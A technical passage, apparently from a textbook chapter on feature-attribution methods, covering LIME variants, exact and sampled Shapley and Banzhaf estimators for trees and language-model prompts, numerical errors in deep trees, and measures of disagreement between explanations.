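Several modified versions of LIME aim to reduce the variation between runs. DLIME avoids random draws by grouping the training data into clusters and fitting the linear model to the real rows in the cluster closest to the input. S-LIME keeps drawing copies until a statistical test indicates that another run would probably select the same features. BayLIME combines the copies with prior beliefs about the scores, which might come from another explanation method. GLIME draws copies from the neighbourhood where the kernel gives high weight, instead of drawing them widely and then giving most of them almost no weight. This also prevents the penalty from dominating the fit when the kernel is narrow.

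These methods do not all estimate the same thing. S-LIME estimates the same scores as LIME more reliably, so it keeps any problem caused by the bins or the kernel width. In the income example, it would consistently give a decisive column a score of zero. DLIME uses real rows instead of artificial ones, but the features in real rows are correlated, so the linear model may separate the effects of income and a steady job poorly. BayLIME's scores can be very stable simply because its prior is strong, in which case they may reflect the prior more than the model.

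A stability score is a poor way to choose between versions of LIME, because a method that always gave every feature the same score would be perfectly stable. It seems better to choose the settings first, based on what the explanation should describe, and then reduce the variation until it no longer affects the conclusions.

### Settings to record

Writing "we used LIME with default settings" is not enough to let someone else reproduce an explanation, since the defaults depend on the type of input, the package and sometimes the version. For example, an older version of lime has no setting for the random seed in its table explainer. A reproducible explanation needs a record of:

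- the package and its version, including any wrapper around it
- the version of the model and the output explained (for tables and text, LIME explains the class numbered 1 unless told otherwise)
- the features: the edges of the bins, the rule for splitting words, or the saved borders of the image regions
- the training data behind the bins and their frequencies
- the replacement for a removed feature
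- the number of copies, how LIME drew them, and the random seed
- the distance, including any scaling, and the kernel width as a number
- the limit on the number of features and the method of selecting them
- the type of linear model and its penalty
- the intercept, the linear model's prediction for the original input, and its R², the share of the weighted variation in the outputs that it reproduces
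- the spread of the scores over repeated runs

LIME computes the intercept, the linear model's prediction and the R² in every run, so reporting them takes no extra computation. The linear model predicts 101 for the four-region photograph, while the classifier outputs 130. A reader who saw this gap would know that the scores leave out a large interaction. For tabular data, a high R² is weaker evidence of a good fit near the applicant than it seems, because it measures the fit to copies that mostly lie far from the applicant.

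## Estimating the scores when there are many features

Most models can run quickly on every subset of ten features. But twenty features have about a million subsets, and a prompt with 100 sentences has about 10³⁰. Unless we know something about how the model works, we have to run it on every subset to compute exact Shapley or Banzhaf values, because each v(S) enters every feature's score with a non-zero weight. Skipping even one subset would leave all the scores uncertain.

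However, most of the weights are tiny. In a Banzhaf value, each output has a weight of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so with 100 features no single output has much effect on the score. In a Shapley value, the outputs for the empty and full sets each have a weight of 1/n, while any one set of medium size has almost none. A good sample of subsets can therefore give accurate estimates. For decision trees, some algorithms can also compute exact scores without running the model on each subset.

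### Exact scores for decision trees

Consider again the tree that splits on income first and then, for high incomes, on the job, and outputs 100 only for applicants with both. Half of the training rows have a high income, and 80% of those have a steady job. For an applicant with both, only the leaf worth 100 matters. Because the path-dependent rule weights each branch by its share of the training rows, v(S) is a product with one factor per feature:

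v(S) = 100 × (1 if income is kept, 0.5 if not) × (1 if the job is kept, 0.8 if not)

For the Banzhaf value, a separate coin toss decides whether each feature is included, so the average of this product is the product of the averages. Income's factor averages 0.75 and the job's averages 0.9. An algorithm can therefore keep a running product as it moves down the branch. The product starts at 1, becomes 0.75 at the income split and 0.675 at the job split. Multiplying it by the leaf's value gives 67.5. To score income, the algorithm divides this by income's average factor and multiplies by the difference that income makes, 1 − 0.5, which gives 67.5 / 0.75 × 0.5 = 45. The same steps give the job a score of 67.5 / 0.9 × 0.2 = 15.

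For the Shapley value, the algorithm needs a list instead of a single number, because the weight of a subset depends on how many features it keeps. The list has an entry for each possible number of kept features. After both splits, the entries are 0.4 for no features kept, 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 for one, and 1 for both. Each new feature on the branch adds an entry and changes all the others, so the work at each split grows with the depth of the tree. To score income, the algorithm removes income's factor from the list, which leaves 0.8 and 1. These average 0.9, so income's score is 100 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 45. The two methods agree here because there are only two features.

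The original TreeSHAP removes each feature separately at every leaf. In their 2021 preprint, Karczmarz and colleagues instead add up the lists from the leaves below a split and remove the split's feature from the sum once. The table gives the running times for one input, up to a constant factor. T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree, D the depth and R the number of data rows that the marginal rule uses as baselines.

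| Algorithm | Removal rule | Shapley values | Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TreeSHAP approach | Path-dependent | TLD² + n | TLD + n |
| Adding up the leaves first | Path-dependent | TLD + n | TL + n |
| TreeSHAP with background data | Marginal | TRL + n | TRL + n |

In *Improved feature importance computation for tree models based on the Banzhaf value*, the published version of this work, Karczmarz, Michalak and colleagues (2022) compare the number of steps needed for T trees with L leaves each, depth D and n features. Their Banzhaf algorithm takes on the order of TL + n steps, compared with TLD² + n for Shapley values. For one tree with 1,000 leaves and a depth of 20, that is roughly 1,000 steps compared with 400,000. Their own faster Shapley algorithm would need about 20,000.

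The last row of the table covers the marginal rule, under which Banzhaf values are no faster to compute than Shapley values. With a single baseline row, an altered input reaches a given leaf only if r particular features are kept and s others are removed. Each factor is then 0 or 1, and the algorithm needs no list. Each of the r features receives (r − 1)! s! / (r + s)! of the leaf's value under the Shapley value, and 1/2ʳ⁺ˢ⁻¹ of it under the Banzhaf value. Speed is therefore a reason to prefer Banzhaf values only under the path-dependent rule, which Wettenstein and colleagues describe as the more widely used of the two for tree models.

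### Rounding errors in deep trees

Removing a feature from the list requires repeated subtraction. In the example, the algorithm starts from the last entry, 1, and computes the next as 1.3 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. On a longer branch, each entry depends on the one before it, so rounding errors build up. The entries can also become very large, because 50 features have about 10¹⁴ subsets of size 25. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so a small difference between two numbers of that size has few correct digits.

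Karczmarz and colleagues tested this on an artificial tree. Its first split sends an input either to a subtree whose leaves are all 0 or to an identically shaped one whose leaves are all 777. Only the feature at that split affects the output, so every other feature should score zero. The errors in the Shapley values grew exponentially with depth and dominated the results at a depth of about 50, while those in the Banzhaf values stayed negligible.

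They also found that two implementations of the Shapley value ordered the ten most important features differently in a realistic model, an ensemble of trees of depth 4 trained on American health survey data. The implementations' scores differed by less than 1% on average, and errors can't build up much at a depth of 4, so the features that changed places were probably almost tied.

Newer algorithms avoid the list by using the fact that the Shapley value is the average of the weighted Banzhaf values over all p from 0 to 1. For any fixed p, the coin tosses are independent, so one running number is again enough. TreeGrad-Shap, which Li and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, repeats the calculation for about D/2 well-chosen values of p and combines the results into the exact Shapley value. Its running time grows with LD, like that of the earlier fast algorithms.

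One of those is Linear TreeShap, published in 2022, which stores each list as the values of a polynomial at several points. Recovering the entries requires solving a system of equations, which can make small rounding errors much larger. Li and colleagues found that the system's condition number, which measures this possible growth, exceeds 100,000 at a depth of 20. They report that Linear TreeShap's error can be up to 10¹⁵ times larger than TreeGrad-Shap's. This extreme case comes from deep trees trained on one dataset with 11 features, few enough to compute the right answer from all the subsets, and the errors are averages over five inputs.

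The same weakness affects the software that most people use. Wettenstein and colleagues trained increasingly deep trees on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, and measured how far the sum of the scores was from the correct total. The original TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32. Quadrature-TreeSHAP, their own method, remained stable with eight values of p. For scores of single features, it does the same calculation as TreeGrad-Shap but uses the same number of values of p at any depth. On nine models, the two methods' scores never differed by more than 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

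Quadrature-TreeSHAP was also faster than the original TreeSHAP on all 12 models in the benchmark, by factors of 1.06 to 10.59 on an ordinary processor. The original was slowest on an ensemble of 10,000 trees of depth 16, where it took 52 seconds to explain 1,000 images and Quadrature-TreeSHAP took 5.6 seconds. The team merged the code for ordinary processors into XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles, and expected it to appear in the release after version 3.2.0. The shap package calls XGBoost's own code when it explains XGBoost models with the path-dependent rule, so its users would get the new method without changing their code.

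The Banzhaf value therefore retains little of its numerical advantage. The 2021 finding was correct for the algorithms of the time, and it still holds for anyone using older software to explain very deep trees. The newer algorithms compute Shapley values about as accurately as Banzhaf values, because they average a few weighted Banzhaf values. Shapley values still take longer to compute. Eight values of p require up to eight times as much arithmetic as one, but they take less than eight times as long in practice because processors can handle several values at once. The extra time could matter to someone scoring millions of rows, but would hardly be noticeable for a single decision.

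### Sampling subsets for any model

Other models, such as neural networks, have no such shortcut, so we have to estimate their scores from a sample of subsets. The simplest approach is Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates each feature's score separately. To estimate the front wheel's Banzhaf value in the photograph, we toss a coin for each of the other regions to decide whether to include it, run the classifier with and without the wheel, and average the difference over many repetitions. Each repetition takes two runs and helps estimate only one feature's score.

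For Shapley values, we can instead draw a random order and add the features one at a time. This takes n + 1 runs and gives one marginal contribution for every feature. The contributions from each order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates do too, however few orders we draw.

Sample reuse, which Liu and colleagues call Maximum Sample Reuse, uses every run of the model to estimate every feature's score. It draws random subsets, deciding by coin toss whether to include each feature, and runs the model once on each subset. A feature's score is then the average output over the subsets that contain it, minus the average over those that don't. But the two averages come from different subsets, so the effects of all the other features add noise. In Monte Carlo sampling, the other features are the same in both runs, so their separate effects cancel.

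KernelSHAP and Kernel Banzhaf reduce this noise by fitting a linear model, which estimates all the features' effects together. A fit over all subsets provably returns the Shapley or Banzhaf values, but both methods use only a sample of the subsets. KernelSHAP draws subsets according to the Shapley weights, so with 100 features it is about 25 times as likely to draw a subset of size 1 as one of size 50. Kernel Banzhaf includes each feature with probability 1/2, so nearly all its subsets contain about half the features.

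Kernel Banzhaf also pairs each subset with its complement, the set of features the subset leaves out. Liu and colleagues took this idea from later versions of KernelSHAP and found that it improved their estimates, although their theoretical guarantee is almost the same without it. Pairing helps because subtracting the complement's output from the subset's output splits an interaction between two features equally, so only interactions among three or more features add noise. In the loan example, the model outputs 75 with both facts and 40 with neither, a difference of 35. It outputs 50 with income alone and 45 with the job alone, a difference of 5. The Banzhaf values are 20 for income and 15 for the job, which match both differences exactly (20 + 15 = 35 and 20 − 15 = 5) despite the 20-point interaction.

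We compare the methods on the photograph with 96 extra regions of sky, which makes 100 regions. Suppose each method gets 2,000 runs, and Monte Carlo sampling divides them equally, so each region gets ten pairs. The table gives the approximate standard errors in points. Its last column is the relative squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors in all the scores divided by the sum of the squared exact scores.

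| Method | Front wheel | Road | One region of sky | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 13.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.203 |
| Sample reuse | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.095 |
| Kernel Banzhaf | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.025 |

Monte Carlo sampling does badly on the front wheel, which adds 100 points a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. But it scores the road and the sky exactly, because their marginal contributions never vary. This makes it the best method for an auditor who only wants to know whether a model uses postcode. If postcode never changes v, it would score exactly zero, whereas the other two methods would give it a small score by chance. The auditor could also use all 2,000 runs on that one feature.

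### Kernel Banzhaf on eight datasets

Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on eight tabular datasets with 8 to 241 features. Each method could run the model 20n times for n features, which is 280 runs for Adult, a dataset of personal attributes and incomes with 14 features. They repeated the test 50 times, and the next table shows the median relative squared errors. The last column, which is not from their paper, shows the error that sample reuse would have on average if the model had no interactions.

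| Dataset | Features | Monte Carlo | Sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf | Sample reuse, no interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 | 0.0438 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 | 0.0464 |
| Bank | 16 | 0.0169 | 0.0512 | 0.0012 | 0.0469 |
| German Credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 | 0.0475 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | 0.0000 | 0.0494 |
| BRCA | 100 | 0.0114 | 0.0533 | 0.0005 | 0.0495 |
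| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 | 0.0495 |
| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 | 0.0498 |

The square roots of these figures give the typical error relative to the size of the scores. On Adult, it was about 2% for Kernel Banzhaf, 11% for Monte Carlo sampling and 22% for sample reuse.

The last column is calculated for a model that only adds up separate effects β₁ to βₙ. In such a model, a coin toss for feature j adds βⱼ²/4 to the variance of the output. Each of the two averages in sample reuse covers about 10n runs, so the squared error in one score is about the sum of the other features' βⱼ², divided by 20n. Summing over all features gives a relative squared error of (n − 1)/(20n), whatever the sizes of the effects.

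The measured errors for sample reuse are close to this value on every dataset, which suggests that the models were nearly additive. Near-additivity favours Kernel Banzhaf, because a linear fit has no error on an additive model once it has enough runs. On Adult, Kernel Banzhaf's error was a nineteenth of Monte Carlo's and an eightieth of sample reuse's. Its advantage is smaller in the photograph with 100 regions, where a three-way interaction accounts for most of the output. There, its error is about an eighth of Monte Carlo's and a quarter of sample reuse's. Kernel Banzhaf still has the lowest error, but an analyst explaining a model with large interactions shouldn't expect an error of 0.0006 from 20n runs.

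The theoretical guarantee depends on interactions in the same way. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed level of accuracy and confidence, the number of runs must grow only slightly faster than n. The accuracy is relative to γ, the ratio of what the linear fit misses to what it captures. They believe their method cannot avoid this dependence on γ. Tests on large inputs are also limited in practice, because exact scores for comparison are available for 100 or 200 features only when the model has a special structure, such as that of a decision tree.

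The running time depends almost entirely on the model. Fitting 100 coefficients to 2,000 outputs takes about 20 million arithmetic steps, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second, while 2,000 runs of a large neural network may take many minutes. The marginal removal rule multiplies the number of runs because each v(S) is an average over many rows. With 100 baseline rows, 2,000 subsets require 200,000 runs.

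### Estimation error and differences between the methods

All these errors measure the distance from the exact Banzhaf values, so we can't use them to judge whether Banzhaf values are the right scores to report. With unlimited runs, Kernel Banzhaf would give the front wheel 25 points and KernelSHAP would give it 33.3, and each figure would be the exact value that the method is meant to estimate.

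If someone runs each method once and the scores differ, the difference combines estimation error with the real difference between the definitions. In the photograph, the exact Shapley and Banzhaf values differ by 8.3 points for each part of the bicycle. This is a relative squared difference of 0.075, measured on the same scale as the errors. Sample reuse with 2,000 runs had an error of 0.095, so its scores would be too noisy to show whether the two definitions give different values. Kernel Banzhaf's error of 0.025 is about a third of the difference, which is small enough to detect the difference but not to measure it precisely.

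Repeating each method several times with different random draws can separate the two effects. The spread within a method estimates its sampling error, and the gap between the two methods' averages estimates the difference between the definitions. Both methods need to use the same v, or the gap will also include the effect of using different removal rules.

Using the same runs to estimate both Shapley and Banzhaf values saves time but works poorly with many features. With 100 features, 60% of the weight in a Shapley value goes to sets with fewer than 30 or more than 69 of the other 99 features. Sampling for Banzhaf values, which includes each feature by a coin toss, produces such a set less than once in 10,000 draws, so it provides almost no direct evidence about the sets that carry most of the weight in a Shapley value.

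### Sparse linear models for prompts

For a language model, the features are often the sentences or passages of a long prompt, and each run takes a lot of compute. ContextCite, published in 2024, estimates how much each part of a prompt contributed to a response. In each run, it removes each part with probability 1/2 and measures how likely the model would be to produce the original response from what remains. It then fits a linear model to the results of these runs.

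The fit is a lasso regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and so sets small coefficients to exactly zero. This suits long prompts because usually only a few sentences matter for a given response. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how many features matter and grows only slowly with the total number of features. An ordinary fit with 100 sentences needs more than 100 runs.

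Without the penalty, this is the regression behind Kernel Banzhaf, so later authors read ContextCite as an estimate of Banzhaf values. Because coin tosses make the features independent, the penalty moves every score towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, when there are enough runs. If that amount were 5 points, the road in the photograph would score 25 instead of 30, each part of the bicycle would score 20 instead of 25, and every region of sky would score exactly zero. The ranking stays the same, apart from ties at zero, but the scores are too small to report as amounts.

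The scores also depend on the scale ContextCite uses for the probability of the response. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is that probability. A sentence that raises the probability from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 on this scale, and one that raises it from 90% to 99% adds 2.4. Measured in probability, the first effect is more than four times the second. Someone comparing ContextCite with another method should check that both explain the same quantity.

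### Finding the interactions first

A linear model cannot show that two passages matter only in combination, as when a question requires a fact from each. SPEX, published in 2025, looks for such interactions directly. It writes v as a sum of terms in which each feature is coded as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is missing. For the photograph, with a, b, c and d as the codes of the four regions,

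v = 27.5 + 15a + 12.5 × (b + c + d + bc + bd + cd + bcd)

These numbers are called Fourier coefficients. The Banzhaf value of a feature is twice the coefficient of its own term, which gives 30 for the road and 25 for the front wheel. Only nine coefficients are non-zero, and adding 96 more regions of sky to the photograph would not change that. SPEX assumes that, as here, a few coefficients account for most of the output. It chooses its subsets using patterns from error-correcting codes, which let it find the large coefficients without testing every combination.

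ProxySPEX, from the same year, estimates the coefficients by fitting decision trees to a sample of the model's outputs, with the presence or absence of each feature as the input, and then computing the Fourier coefficients of the trees. A tree can represent the complete bicycle exactly with three splits, while a linear model can only approximate it. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, point out that the computation needed to extract the coefficients grows, in the worst case, as 4 to the power of the tree's depth, so ProxySPEX has to discard some of them. They also note that the results describe the trees, which may differ from the model.

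ProxySHAP also starts by fitting trees, which serve as a proxy for the model. It then computes the proxy's exact scores from the conditions for reaching each leaf, as TreeSHAP does with a single baseline row. The time needed no longer grows exponentially with depth, and the same trees provide either set of scores. The trees must still be fitted to a suitable sample, because trees fitted only to half-complete prompts may be wrong about nearly empty ones, which matter for Shapley values.

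ProxySHAP can then correct for the difference between the proxy and the model. By linearity,

score for v = score for the proxy + score for (v − proxy)

The first term is exact, and ProxySHAP estimates the second by sample reuse. The noise in sample reuse depends on the size of the function it is applied to, so if the proxy is good, the remainder is small and so is the noise. An earlier method, RegressionMSR, used this correction for single-feature scores, where it reliably improves accuracy.

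The correction is less dependable for interactions. For Shapley interactions among k features, where k is at least 2, Thies and colleagues prove a bound on its variance that grows as nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. With n = 100 features, nᵏ⁻¹ is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for groups of three. In tests on 32 tabular datasets, the correction improved estimates for pairs when there were enough runs, but it made estimates for larger groups worse in some medium-sized problems. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. In medium-sized problems, it helped only with more than 10,000 runs.

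Thies and colleagues report that ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ across 54 datasets, including text, images and tables, often by a factor of ten or more. ProxySPEX had previously been the most accurate method with few runs, and KernelSHAP-IQ with many. These comparisons concern interactions, so they do not show that ProxySHAP would beat Kernel Banzhaf by the same margin on the scores of single features. Thies and colleagues also used ProxySHAP, with 2,048 runs, to explain how SigLIP-2, a model that matches images with captions, related parts of an image to words.

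### Checking an estimate without the exact scores

With a long prompt, nobody can compute the exact scores to check an estimate against. Repeating the estimation with new draws shows how much the scores vary, but it can miss errors that occur every time. If a proxy is too simple to represent an interaction, every repetition will leave out that interaction, and the scores may be wrong even though they barely vary.

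One way to look for such errors is to leave some runs out of the fit and check how well the fitted model predicts them. A poor prediction means different things for different methods. For the photograph with 100 regions, even the best linear model accounts for only 53% of the variation in the output. Kernel Banzhaf's scores would still approach the exact Banzhaf values as the number of runs increased, because the best linear fit defines those values, however poor that fit is. The poor prediction would only mean that the scores need more runs. For an uncorrected tree proxy, it would be a reason to distrust the scores themselves, because they describe a function that behaves differently from the model being explained.

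## Measuring how far the explanations differ

The scores that two methods give for the same prediction are hard to compare. LIME reports coefficients, Shapley values add up to a fixed total, and Banzhaf values usually do not. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 24 said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. Instead, 21 of the 25 compare which features rank highest, 19 compare the signs of the scores, 18 compare the order of the top features, and 16 check whether one feature of interest, such as salary, outranks another, such as credit score.

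### Seven ways to compare two rankings

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them concern the top k features of each explanation, ranked by the size of the score whatever its sign:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts only common features that have the same rank in both.
- Sign agreement counts only common features that have the same sign in both.
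- Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign.

The other two apply to any set of features that the reader cares about. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that come in the same order in both explanations. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient,

1 − 6 Σ d² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Karczmarz and colleagues use a seventh measure, the Cayley distance, which is the smallest number of swaps that turns one ranking into the other. Each swap exchanges two features, which need not be neighbours.

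These measures can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an explanation of a loan score assigns 24 points to income, 12 to the job, 9 to savings, −7 to debts, 4 to age and 1 to postcode. The table compares this explanation with three others, using k = 3 for the first four measures and all six features for the rest.

| Measure | Postcode scores 26, the rest unchanged | Income and postcode exchange scores | The job scores −12, the rest unchanged |
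|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | 0.14 | −0.43 | 1 |
| Swaps | 5 | 1 | 0 |

When postcode rises to the top, every other feature moves down one place, and restoring the original order takes five swaps although only one score has changed. When income and postcode exchange scores, one swap restores the order, but the rank correlation is negative because the most important feature has become the least important. The second explanation is therefore closer to the original than the first by number of swaps, but further from it by rank correlation. In the last column, the order matches the original exactly, but an applicant would learn that a steady job counted against them.

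The right measure depends on what the reader of the explanation will see. If a bank gives applicants their three main reasons, feature and sign agreement at k = 3 matter most. An auditor who asks about postcode needs its rank and score in each explanation, and an average over all features could hide a difference in either.

For two random rankings of n features, feature agreement would average k/n, rank agreement 1/n, pairwise rank agreement 1/2 and rank correlation 0. With seven features and k = 5, feature agreement would average 0.71 and could not fall below 0.6. A feature agreement of 0.8 would therefore be weak evidence of agreement with seven features, but strong evidence with 100.

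### Shapley and Banzhaf rankings in tree models

Karczmarz and colleagues tested whether Shapley and Banzhaf values rank features in the same order. They used four datasets, ranging from 506 rows to about 1.5 million, which cover Boston house prices, American health surveys (NHANES), customers' interest in health insurance, and flight delays. On each dataset, they trained a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of 100 or 250 fairly shallow trees, and a single tree that could grow much deeper. They computed both values with exact algorithms and the same path-dependent removal rule, so neither random sampling nor the removal rule can explain differences between the rankings.

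They first compared global impacts, which are each feature's absolute scores summed over the whole dataset. For three of the boosted models, the 20 most important features (or all of them, if there were fewer) came in the same order under Shapley and Banzhaf values, and for flights there were small differences. For the single trees, the results ranged from indistinguishable to slightly different, except on health insurance, where the preprint reports major differences. Sankowski's slides on the published version, *Can algorithmics be useful in machine learning?*, describe the averages for what seems to be the same dataset as virtually indistinguishable for both kinds of model. Numerical error may therefore have caused the major differences in the preprint.

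Explanations of single predictions differ more. The table shows the average number of swaps between the two rankings of the top 3, 10 and 20 features. If a feature appears in only one list, Karczmarz and colleagues add it to the end of the other. The last row, which is not from their paper, gives the average for two random orders of the same features.

| Dataset and number of columns | Model | Maximum depth | Top 3 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
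|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES, 79 | Boosted | 4 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 1.53 |
| Health insurance, 14 | Boosted | 4 | 0.02 | 0.73 | – |
| Boston, 13 | Boosted | 6 | 0.02 | 1.05 | – |
| Flights, 647 | Boosted | 10 | 0.23 | 3.08 | 8.63 |
| Boston, 13 | Single tree | 10 | 0.08 | 1.73 | – |
| NHANES, 79 | Single tree | 40 | 0.33 | 4.33 | 11.62 |
| Health insurance, 14 | Single tree | 60 | 1.10 | 6.79 | – |
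| Flights, 647 | Single tree | 100 | 0.84 | 6.39 | 14.11 |
| Random orders | | | 1.17 | 7.07 | 16.40 |

An average of 0.02 swaps means that at most 2% of predictions had a different top three, because each difference requires at least one swap. Sankowski reports that the top three features and their order matched for 98% of data points. For a reader who sees only the top three features, the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf values would hardly ever have mattered in three of the four boosted models, but it could have mattered for up to 23% of predictions in the flights model.

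At the other extreme, the two rankings for the single health insurance tree were almost as far apart as random orders of the same features. Karczmarz and colleagues attribute the large differences in deep trees to numerical errors in the Shapley values, and show a prediction from this tree for which two implementations of the Shapley value disagree badly. This proves that the errors exist, but not that they account for most of the 6.79 swaps. The dataset has so few columns that one could run the tree on every subset of them, at most 16,384, for a sample of customers. Comparing the resulting exact values would show whether numerical errors cause most of the swaps in this dataset.

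Differences in the sizes of the scores follow the same pattern. Sankowski reports an average difference for top features of below 5% in smaller models and below 20% in larger ones. The root mean square difference, which gives more weight to large gaps, reached 50% in the large model even for top features. This suggests that the methods gave similar scores for most predictions and very different scores for a minority.

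### Interactions and the averages that hide them

High-order interactions are the most likely reason for the pattern in the boosted models. Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ only when three or more features interact, and the number of features that interact in a tree cannot exceed its depth. The average number of swaps in the top ten rises with depth, from 0.34 and 0.73 at depth 4 to 1.05 at depth 6 and 3.08 at depth 10.

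Four models are too few to establish this, and the flights model also has by far the most columns. Karczmarz and colleagues point out that individual scores are smaller when a model uses many features, so small differences change the order more often. But the NHANES model has 79 columns and the fewest swaps in its top ten, so the number of columns can't be the whole explanation. The single Boston tree still averaged 1.73 swaps, although its depth of 10 is too small for serious rounding errors. The other single trees could grow beyond depth 32, where Wettenstein and colleagues found the original TreeSHAP unstable, so the figures for those trees mix rounding errors with real differences.

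Averaging over a dataset can remove even real differences. Karczmarz and colleagues proved that global impacts agree exactly if three conditions hold. Every feature has two possible values, every combination of values is equally common in the data, and the model is monotone, meaning that changing a feature from no to yes never raises the output for one input and lowers it for another. Any method that averages marginal contributions with non-negative weights that add up to 1 then gives feature i the global impact

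½ Σ | f(x) − f(x with feature i reversed) |

where the sum runs over all inputs x. The proof goes as follows:

1. Under the marginal rule, i's marginal contribution to a set S is half the average of f(x′) − f(x′ with i reversed), over every input x′ that matches x on i and on the features in S.
2. Because the model is monotone, all these differences have the same sign, so one can take their absolute values before averaging.
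3. Now add up the results for every x. Each x′ matches 2ⁿ⁻|S|⁻¹ different inputs, and has a weight of 1 divided by that number in each average, so it counts exactly once.
4. Every set S therefore gives the same total, and it makes no difference how a method weights the sets.

The theorem guarantees nothing about a single prediction. Suppose a bank's model outputs 100 for applicants with a high income, a steady job and no debts, and 0 for everyone else. If all eight combinations of these features are equally common, the theorem's conditions hold. The table gives income's score for applicants with a high income.

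| Applicant's job and debts | Share of these applicants | Shapley value of income | Banzhaf value of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 1/4 | 29.2 | 28.1 |
| One favourable | 1/2 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| Neither favourable | 1/4 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Average | | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The two averages are equal, although none of the individual scores are. These differences can also change how the facts rank. Suppose the model adds 57 points for applicants who have an account with the bank, and half of all applicants do, independently of the other facts. Both methods give the account 28.5 points for anyone who has one. For an applicant with all four facts in their favour, the account ranks last by Shapley value and first by Banzhaf value. The model is still monotone, and the global impacts still agree exactly.

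Real data rarely meet these conditions, so the theorem illustrates how averaging can produce agreement but doesn't fully explain the experimental results. In the abstract of their 2021 preprint, Karczmarz and colleagues claim that Banzhaf values provide "essentially the same explanations" as Shapley values. In the published version, they apply the phrase "essentially the same" only to average importance scores, and the evidence supports this narrower claim much better. For single predictions, the original claim holds for the top three features of most of the boosted models, but not for the flights model's top ten or for the deep single trees.

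Readers of later papers can easily miss this distinction. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write that Banzhaf and Shapley values often rank features similarly in practice, citing earlier work. The swap counts above come only from trees, and there is no simple reason to expect the same counts for neural networks, which have no depth limit to cap how many features can interact at once.

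Two methods can give equal scores while relying on different evidence. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) gives an example with three interchangeable players, where one alone earns 3, any two together earn 5 and all three earn 6. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 2 for every player. But half of each player's Shapley value comes from adding the player to an empty group, while half of the Banzhaf value comes from adding the player to a group of one.

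### LIME and SHAP on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME and KernelSHAP with each other and with four methods that use the model's gradient. The table shows the data they used.

| Data | Features | Models | Predictions explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, on defendants' risk of reoffending | 7 columns | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees | 1,482 |
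| German Credit, on loan applicants | 20 columns | The same four types | 200 |
| AG News, sentences from news articles | Words | LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 7,600 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012, photographs | Image regions | ResNet-18, a neural network for images | 1,449 |

They tried to keep sampling error small by increasing the number of samples until the scores hardly changed. For COMPAS, KernelSHAP used all 128 subsets, which gives exact Shapley values. LIME used 3,000 samples for both tables.

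On the COMPAS neural network, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. Random rankings would also show some of that gap, because k was 5 and there were only 7 features. For multiple defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations, which is better evidence of real disagreement. Rank agreement fell as k increased. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, and at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because more features can be ordered in more ways, and a complex model is harder to approximate with a simple one.

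For text, k was 11, a quarter of the average sentence length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, compared with about 0.02 for random rankings. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4. These figures may include more sampling error than those for tables, because LIME and KernelSHAP used only 500 samples for sentences that averaged about 44 words. Checking that scores have stopped changing much gives weaker evidence of accuracy than comparing them with exact scores, which is impossible at that length.

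LIME and KernelSHAP agreed far better on images.

| Measure, LIME against KernelSHAP on images | Average |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |
| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |

This result does not show that the two methods generally agree on images. The regions came from PASCAL VOC's object outlines, which usually divide a photograph into only a few parts, and a few regions can be ranked in only a few orders. LIME's default segmentation can produce many more regions. The choice of features also mattered for the gradient methods, which score individual pixels. The rank correlation between two of them, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, was 0.001.

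### What practitioners do about a disagreement

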